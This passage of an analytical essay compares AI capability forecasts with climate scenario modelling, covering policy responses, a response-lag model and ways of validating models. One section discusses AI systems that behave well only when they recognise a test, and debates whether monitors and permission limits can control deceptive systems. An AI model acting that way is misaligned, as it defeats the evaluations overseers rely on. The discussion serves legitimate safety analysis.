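But the condition is stricter than a no-policy baseline. A climate modeller who removes climate policy still keeps recessions, local opposition to mines and other ordinary obstacles. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" also excludes a company that chooses to pause or a town that refuses a data centre. This sets an upper limit on speed, closer to a highest plausible scenario than to business as usual. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues that AI has no business-as-usual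 scenario, because even today's systems will change work and culture, and that many people underestimate how much society may resist.

A forecast of an upper limit on the speed of progress is also easier to refute if progress is fast than if it is slow. If an Automated Coder arrives much earlier than the forecasters thought likely, they were wrong, because progress can't be faster than is feasible. If it arrives late, they can say that somebody slowed it down, but they need evidence for that claim.

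Lifland and colleagues state the condition directly before their headline chart of dates for the Automated Coder, but readers can easily miss it because they label the charted forecasts "all-things-considered". The label means that they adjusted the model's output for its known faults, but anyone who sees the chart alone could reasonably assume that they had also accounted for government responses.

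Treating a forecast that assumes no slowdown as an overall forecast can cause a large error. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder is November 2027 if nobody slows progress, so he gives it a 50% chance by then on that condition. A reader who accepts this forecast but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to push it past that date should put the overall probability at 35% (0.7 × 0.5) rather than 50%.

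A related misunderstanding affected *AI 2027*. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year (the mode) and that the medians were somewhat later. At publication, the medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode can come well before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. *AI 2027* includes an ending in which people slow AI down, and its stated goal was predictive accuracy, so readers were right to treat it as a forecast. By contrast, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts how people mistook RCP8.5 for a prediction of where the world was heading.

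*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), labels its scenarios as tools for testing policy and "not predictions". That is good practice, but many readers ignored similar warnings that the IPCC attached to its scenarios. Publishing a second set of dates that includes the forecasters' best guess about policy would probably help more than a warning.

The condition addresses only part of the criticism. Capability forecasts do leave out policy response, and the AI Futures Project now says so. They also leave out adaptation. This doesn't make the forecast dates wrong, because adaptations such as better email filters don't affect when AI becomes able to write software, but it is an error when someone uses those dates to estimate harm.

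### Why the response may come too late

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users determine how quickly it is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one survey found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. The survey doesn't show how often they used ChatGPT or whether it changed a treatment, so the finding is weak evidence of rapid change in medicine.

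The project has a better argument about AI companies themselves, which understand the technology, face little regulation and can use a new system in their own research as soon as it is ready. If that research produces much more capable systems, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories won't give institutions much time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to run into limits of its own, such as the need to learn from the real world. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI learns from experience, which could improve. This is a fair reply about learning, but self-driving cars would still need careful testing before being sold in large numbers.

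Some harms also leave no chance to learn. Speed limits and airbags followed many thousands of crashes, and governments took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some damage could be permanent. In such a case, society would never reach the last step of their cycle, checking what worked and trying again.

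The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when Cowen described a split over COVID. Some people extrapolated its exponential growth, while others trusted the general rule that the world rarely changes quickly. Waiting for certainty used up the time in which preparation would have helped most. The project admits that it could instead have picked an unfounded scare, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The comparison supports preparing for a serious risk before the evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't show whether AI is more like COVID or the comet.

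Adaptation to AI could fail in a way that adaptation to warming can't, because an AI system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. A sea wall works the same whether or not engineers are inspecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI to detect deception and limit any system's permissions. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable for systems near human level, but expects them to fail against far more capable ones.

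In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as intended, that evaluations often miss failures, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They still disagree about whether outside controls would work on systems that outperform the best people at nearly everything, a question that evidence from weaker systems cannot fully settle.

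Finally, forecasters may leave out a response because they are trying to bring it about. The AI Futures Project has published proposals for slowing AI development alongside its forecast dates. If its forecast assumed governments would adopt these proposals, governments would have less reason to do so. This is a good reason to publish a forecast that assumes no slowdown, provided readers can see that it does.

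Modellers also can't safely assume a strong response. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists climate disasters that led to far less action than campaigners had hoped, including Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call governments' investment in resilience underwhelming, and blame the number of agencies, legislators and local bodies that would have to cooperate. A modeller can't count the benefits of their preferred policy until somebody carries it out, even though it may be the best one available.

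### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

Governments did respond to AI during these two years. The table combines details from three 2026 articles: The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

| Measure | Timing | Effect |
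|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| Federal executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary framework for government access to top models up to 30 days before release |
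| Commerce Department's use of export controls | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, then restored them |

OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The executive order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as licensing in practice.

These events are evidence against any forecast that treats government inaction as the expected future. They are much weaker evidence that governments can slow AI. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose, report and submit to audits, and don't limit how capable a system may be. The withdrawal lasted 19 days and concerned models Anthropic had already built. Capabilities, as measured by METR's time horizons, kept growing throughout. Progress might have been faster without these measures, but nobody can observe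 that. Growth under light rules is also weak evidence of what a strict limit on computing power would do.

Governments' record on responding quickly to AI is mixed. Illinois's audits will begin about 18 months after the state enacted the law. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the first auditors would face systems that can complete tasks 32 times as long as systems could when the law was enacted. That supports the worry that AI will advance faster than legislation can respond. But the Commerce Department showed that a government can take a model off the market quickly when it already has the legal power.

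Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay while the executive order was still a rumour. They considered pre-release testing a fairly mild intervention. They hoped to avoid more drastic action, but warned that governments would end up taking it if they neglected resilience. They judge how drastic a measure is partly by whether it burdens companies instead of the people who cause harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The forced withdrawal did both, so their political prediction looks good so far.

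They also argued that restrictions give defenders only months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) supports this. When a company restricts its best model, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download a similar one. That is enough time for a software company to fix many flaws, but probably not for a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff.

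Developers have themselves held back some systems. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Delaying public release reduces misuse by outsiders but doesn't necessarily slow research. The Automated Coder is a milestone that an AI company reaches internally, so a company could reach it on schedule without releasing anything.

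A company that uses an unreleased system for its own research has deployed it where regulators and the public can see very little. This complicates the view that risk arises mainly when AI spreads through society. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and both camps had agreed in their joint statement that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

### Which predictions the record tests

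Faster progress in AI methods doesn't by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about what happens after methods improve. They have applied the same reasoning to evidence that seemed to favour them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers who had moved towards their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might not have understood that view.

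Data on AI use are a better test, and so far they mostly support slow diffusion. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. These figures describe ordinary employers. Evidence from inside AI companies points the other way, since METR found signs that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

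Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions about AI's abilities. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie is consistent with the prediction, because AI should stop improving near the human level if people are already close to the limit. It is also consistent with the opposite view, that AI will keep improving past the human level. A clear and repeated AI lead over the professional team would count against the prediction.

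Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction was that AI would not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. The finding doesn't refute their exact prediction, but AI's advantage in ordinary persuasion makes it harder to believe that people are near the limit of persuasive ability.

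Both camps underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In their joint statement, they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By December 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by the LessWrong writer djbinder, AI had helped resolve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. Mathematics needs no laboratory or regulatory approval, so Narayanan and Kapoor's limits should matter least there. Similar progress in medicine, where new treatments must pass clinical trials, would be stronger evidence against those limits.

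According to the joint statement, the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, developers built and deployed AI that could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Kapoor and Narayanan added that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic is early but uncertain evidence that this is happening.

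## Adding human response to an AI risk model: a worked example

Nearly everyone expects people to respond to dangerous AI, and the dispute is largely about whether they will respond soon enough. A very small model can show how much the speed of the response matters. Its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

Suppose a threat doubles every d months. Defences, which here include everything from software patches to laws, match the threat as it stood L months ago. The threat has doubled L/d times since then, so it exceeds the defences by a factor of

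threat / defences = 2^(L/d)

| Case | Doubling time (d) | Response lag (L) | Threat relative to defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hazard | 30 years | 10 years | 1.26 |
| Fast AI threat | 3.6 months | 18 months | 32 |
| The same, with faster defence | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 |
| The same, with slower development | 7.2 months | 18 months | 5.7 |
| The same, with both | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.4 |

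The 3.6-month figure is the recent doubling time of METR's time horizons, and the 18-month figure is roughly the delay between Illinois's audit law and the first audits. People take ten years to respond to the slow hazard and are only 26% behind, but they are behind the AI threat by a factor of 32 even though they respond to it more than six times as fast. A modeller who assumes no response is wrong in both cases, but the mistake matters much more for the slow hazard, where the response almost keeps up.

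The gap is very sensitive to d. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. At threefold a year, the same 18-month lag gives a gap of only 5. The post predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If so, the gap would shrink without any new policy, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

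### Faster defence and slower development

Cutting L represents faster defence. Software companies might fix flaws within weeks, or a legislature might give a regulator standing powers so that each new danger doesn't need a new law. Raising d represents slower development, for example because of a limit on computing power. In the formula, halving L and doubling d have the same effect, so the model can't show which is better. That depends on what each would cost and whether anyone can do it.

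They do differ in timing. If developers double d overnight, defenders still have to catch up with 18 months of fast growth, so the gap takes 18 months to fall from 32 to 5.7. After nine months it is still about 13.

A temporary pause narrows the gap only for a while. Suppose developers stop for six months and then resume at the old pace. The gap narrows to 10 during the pause, stays there for a year, and then widens again, returning to 32 two years after the pause began. A pause would do more lasting good if defenders used it to shorten their lag, for instance by replacing old equipment in hospitals.

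Giving defenders a new system six months before attackers can get it also reduces the gap to 10, and keeps it there as long as the head start continues. Restricting access to the best models gives defenders a head start of about six months, provided attackers can't steal the models.

The model also treats L as fixed, although defenders can use AI too. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months are spent on approvals and installation, which AI doesn't speed up, and the other six on finding and fixing flaws, which AI does speed up. If progress doubles in speed, d falls to 1.8 months and the six months become three. The gap then grows from 32 to about 320. It would grow to 1,024 if AI sped up none of the defenders' work, and stay at 32 if AI sped up all of it. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI defence could be described as a disagreement about how much of the 18 months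 AI can speed up.

### From capability to harm

Nobody has established how damage depends on the length of task that AI can complete, so a gap of 32 doesn't necessarily mean 32 times as much damage. If damage rose with the square root of the gap, it would be 5.7 times as large as with no gap. If it rose with the square, it would be 1,024 times as large. The increase can also be capped, since an attack that already succeeds 10% of the time can become at most ten times as successful, however capable the AI is.

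The trend may not apply to the abilities an attacker needs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on several measures at about the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Writing malicious code is probably closer to the measured tasks than deceiving an employee or running a criminal gang. A harm model therefore needs a separate doubling time for each ability, plus a damage function to turn the gap into losses.

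The model breaks down if the first event is irreversible, because it assumes that defenders eventually match every threat, and they can't if the threat has already destroyed their ability to respond. Suppose a new capability brings a 1% chance each month of a permanent catastrophe until defences catch up with it. The total chance of catastrophe is about 17% with an 18-month lag and about 4% with a lag of 3.6 months. The risk now depends on how long people are exposed, so the average size of the gap is of very little use. To get the chance near zero, defenders would have to act before the capability arrives, relying on forecasts or smaller accidents.

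### Scoring inputs and response separately

Climate researchers divided warming by forcing to separate errors in a model's inputs from errors in its physics. AI forecasters could score computing power first and then the capability gained per unit of it:

doublings of capability = doublings of compute × capability doublings per compute doubling

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to double twice in a year, with each doubling bringing 1.5 doublings of capability, for a total of three. Compute doubles only once, but capability still doubles three times. The capability forecast is right, but the forecaster has underestimated the effect of compute by a factor of two. A government that relied on this forecast and limited compute to one doubling a year would expect capability to double 1.5 times, but it would double three times.

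Harm models need to be evaluated in the same way. One could score the capability forecast, then the response lag, then the damage. For cyberattacks, the lag might be the time between the release of AI that can find a certain kind of flaw and when most firms have fixed it. Until someone measures this, L remains a guess, and even a good forecast of d won't make the estimated gap reliable.

This method will work less well for AI than it did for climate. Better algorithms keep changing how much capability a unit of compute produces, whereas the climate's response to forcing is fairly stable. Compute also depends partly on capability, as it does in GATE. *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar difficulty with IAMs, where economic growth and prices are hard to separate from the energy system's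 response to them.

Outsiders also lack the data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report on this risk relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Companies could give such figures to an independent evaluator, who would publish the score without the data, but readers would then have to trust the evaluator.

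### Policy weakened, frozen or strengthened

Van Vuuren and colleagues built the CMIP7 scenarios around policies that governments weaken, freeze or strengthen. An AI modeller could build similar scenarios by changing d and L together. The values in the table are invented.

| Case | What happens | d (months) | L (months) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | States repeal audit and reporting laws | 3.6 | 21.6 | 64 |
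| Frozen | The rules of a stated date stay in place | 3.6 | 18 | 32 |
| Strengthened | Governments limit compute and pay for faster defence | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 |

Readers could see how much the result depends on policy, and evaluators could score whichever case governments followed.

The modeller would have to define "frozen" precisely. AI companies make many of the decisions that matter, so a list of laws isn't enough. If a company has promised to hold back dangerous systems, the modeller has to specify whether the model assumes it keeps that promise. The cases would also go out of date quickly. Climate modellers can use the policies of 2025 for several years, but governments and companies changed their approach to AI several times in 2026 alone.

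The modeller chooses the policy in advance, as in the CMIP7 scenarios, so a serious accident in the model wouldn't make governments act sooner. To represent such a response, L would have to depend on the damage already done, and there have been too few serious AI accidents to estimate that relationship.

### Testing the model on the past

In a hindcast, an AI modeller would start the model in, say, early 2024 with only the data available then, and compare its results with what happened over the next two years. IAM teams have rarely done this. Wilson and colleagues found only scattered examples, such as hindcasts of American energy demand from 1960 to 1990 and of the Indian economy's response to rising oil prices from 2003 to 2006. The tests they list were useful because they led the modellers to revise their assumptions.

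However, several sets of assumptions can fit the same history. In one study that Wilson and colleagues cite, many combinations of parameters roughly reproduced past energy use in transport. The same is true of the response-lag model, where a doubling time of 3.6 months with an 18-month lag gives a gap of 32, and so does a doubling time of 7.2 months with a 36-month lag. If the modeller can observe only the gap, a hindcast can't show which version is right. The difference matters for policy, because cutting the lag by a year would reduce the gap to about 3 in the first version but only to about 10 in the second. Measuring the doubling time separately would show which is right.

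A good hindcast also can't show that a model will work in conditions outside past experience. Wilson and colleagues add that the structure of an economy can change, sometimes because governments acted on the model's results. AI already had one such break in 2024, when growth sped up. A model fitted to the earlier, slower growth would have passed every test until then and afterwards predicted far too little growth. If AI takes over most AI research, another break could follow, and earlier data would not show how large it would be.

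The measurements can change too. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose considerably. A modeller who hindcasts against the revised series would be using information that nobody had at the starting date, so evaluators should keep the old measurements as well as the new ones.

### Excluding runs that contradict recent data

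A model with uncertain inputs produces many runs, and some will already conflict with what has happened. IAM researchers have recently made such runs much easier to find. *Scenario Evaluation Criteria* (Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of tests that a computer can apply, with version numbers so that different groups can use the same standard. The tests were developed for the Scenario Compass Initiative, which collects emissions scenarios from modelling teams.

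The August 2026 version, described in the Scenario Compass Initiative's *Summary*, has three kinds of test. Historical tests compare a scenario's emissions and energy use with data for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025, and a scenario fails if its figures are more than 20% too high or too low. Feasibility tests flag a scenario that would need, for example, more nuclear plants by 2030 than anyone has announced, since a plant takes at least five years to plan and build. Sustainability tests flag scenarios that are possible but undesirable, such as those that store more carbon dioxide underground than is prudent.

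An earlier set of these tests removed most of the scenarios. The table shows how 1,595 of them did on the 2025 values, with a tolerance of 25%. The results come from the supplement to *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, by Riahi, Clarke and colleagues.

| Quantity in 2025 | Passed | Failed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 from energy and industry | 1,406 | 140 | 49 |
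| Energy delivered to users | 1,511 | 20 | 64 |
| Coal | 572 | 966 | 57 |
| Gas | 1,387 | 151 | 57 |
| Oil | 1,462 | 76 | 57 |
| Nuclear | 840 | 698 | 57 |

At least 777 scenarios passed on carbon dioxide but failed on coal. A test of total emissions alone would have kept them. An AI model could similarly get the overall pace of progress right while being badly wrong about chips or staff, so evaluators should test its components as well as its overall result.

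*Mitigation benchmarks* bases its advice to policymakers on the 162 scenarios that remained after the feasibility and sustainability tests. The lowest peak in warming among them is about 1.7°C. Vetting can therefore change the policy advice drawn from a model as well as tidy its data.

#### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance is a matter of judgement. *Edition 2026-06-01* (2026), a version of the criteria from two months earlier, allowed 25% for world coal use instead of 20%. Coal supplied 160 exajoules in 2020, and Riahi and colleagues put the 2025 figure at about 200, so a scenario in which coal use stayed flat after 2020 would pass with a 25% tolerance and just fail with 20%. For carbon dioxide from land use, where estimates vary more, the Scenario Compass Initiative allows 30% for 2025 and uses whichever data source is most lenient.

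AI measurements would need far more leeway than that. Suppose a modeller considers doubling times between 3 and 8 months. With an 18-month lag, the gap could be from 5 to 64. METR's time horizon grew from about 1 hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Keeping only the runs within a factor of two of 27 hours limits the doubling time to between about 3.5 and 5.3 months, which usefully narrows the gap to between about 10 and 36.

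With a 20% tolerance, only doubling times between about 4.0 and 4.5 months would pass vetting. This would exclude 3.6 months, METR's estimate of the current pace, because the average pace since March 2025 was slower. Vetting that strictly would make the model look precise while removing what may be the best estimate. It would also ignore that the measurements could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

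Vetting narrows d because METR measures something close to it, but it can't narrow the lag because there is no comparable data series for how fast defences improve.

#### Automating the checks

Modellers can run such tests throughout a model's development instead of waiting until publication. *Validation of climate mitigation pathways* (Weigmann, Mandaroux and colleagues, 2025) describes a free program, piamValidation, for running them. The user supplies the model's results, reference data and limits. The program calculates the difference for each quantity, region and year, then colours the result green for a pass, yellow for a warning or red for a failure. A modeller can scan thousands of results on a single chart and look up the numbers behind any red square.

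Weigmann and colleagues used it on REMIND. They found that REMIND was building offshore wind farms too slowly, especially in Europe. An old rule in the model kept some sites unavailable until 2050, so they made all the sites available by 2030. They also updated the model's assumptions about what puts people off electric cars, and raised the capital cost of transporting and storing carbon dioxide from $7.50 to $12 a tonne.

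The updated REMIND did better on the chart, but this is partly circular. For carbon storage, the team used a database of announced projects to set limits inside the model, then checked the results against the same database, so the model would naturally pass. The change probably made REMIND more realistic up to 2030, but only later data could show whether it forecasts better. Weigmann and colleagues acknowledge that the value of a check depends on the reference data and limits the user chooses, and that the program can't guarantee that those choices are good.

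An AI company's announced data centres and chip orders could serve as reference data in the same way. They would limit how much computing power a realistic run could assume for the next year or two. But they would do little to limit assumptions about algorithms, which can improve without any construction.

#### Keeping what fails

By default, the Scenario Compass Initiative hides scenarios that fail its historical tests, but users can still display them. AI modellers should do the same with runs that fail their own tests. A rejected run may turn out to be right, as some of the hot climate models may, and outsiders can judge the vetting only if they can see which runs it removed.

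Failing a test against recent data also doesn't prove the model's mechanism is bad. Many of the failed scenarios are old, and the same model could pass if a team reran it from a 2025 starting point.

Vetting can't add scenarios that nobody made. In *Guided Exploration*, the Scenario Compass Initiative calls its database an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning that it contains what teams chose to submit and isn't a representative sample of possible futures. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* points out that the IPCC doesn't limit how many scenarios can come from one model, and argues that the IPCC's collections lack variety. So the share of vetted scenarios that reach some outcome isn't the probability of that outcome. The problem would be worse for AI, because a few small groups produce most of the detailed models. A thousand runs of the AI Futures Model, for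 example, would still represent one group's view of how AI research works.

### Comparing several models

Energy modellers have run organised comparisons since 1976. They give several models the same assumptions and look at how the results differ. AI modellers could give GATE and the AI Futures Model the same path for computing power and the same policy case. Any difference in the results would come from the models' mechanisms, such as how strongly AI speeds up research. At present the two models differ in so many inputs that comparing their results reveals little.

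Such a comparison would be awkward to arrange because GATE simulates a world economy and the AI Futures Model a single company, so the organisers would have to find quantities that both models produce. Agreement between the models would also be weak evidence if they shared assumptions. Wilson and colleagues warn of groupthink in comparison projects, where teams may adopt the same approach or drop results that look out of line. They advise policymakers to rely on models with truly different structures.

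Modellers can also compare a complicated model with a simple one. Wilson and colleagues describe SIMPLE, a deliberately basic model of world farming that matched the main trends in cropland, harvests and prices from 1961 to 2006. This suggested that the larger models had the main relationships right. For AI, METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If the simplified version gives nearly the same dates as the original, critics can concentrate on the few assumptions it contains. But it can't independently confirm those assumptions, because they come from the original.

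### Why one test is not enough

Wilson and colleagues reviewed six ways of evaluating IAMs: hindcasts, comparisons between models, simpler versions of a model, checks of old projections against recent data, checks against broad historical patterns, and sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies the inputs to see which matter most. They concluded that no single method is enough, because each has weaknesses that the others can partly make up for.

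Renewable energy illustrates this. When researchers compared the fastest growth in IAM projections with the fastest growth of earlier technologies, the projections looked reasonable, if slightly low. Checking them against recent construction showed they were far too low. A team that had used only the historical comparison would have had no reason to fix its model.

Sensitivity analysis has a similar limitation. Increasing L by 10%, from 18 to 19.8 months, raises the gap from 32 to about 45. Shortening d by 10% as well raises it to about 69. Varying one input at a time would therefore make the result look more certain than it is. Even varying both wouldn't reveal that the formula leaves out irreversible events, since no value of d or L represents one. Someone has to notice the omission by thinking about the world, or by comparing the formula with a model that includes such events.

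Wilson and colleagues also say that evaluation doesn't make IAMs better at predicting the future, which they regard as outside the models' purpose. They want evaluation to make the models more useful for exploring a policy's consequences. A modeller could reasonably use the response-lag formula to explore what a shorter lag would achieve. Estimating the date of an AI milestone or the probability of catastrophe is harder, and passing these tests wouldn't be enough to show that the estimate is right.
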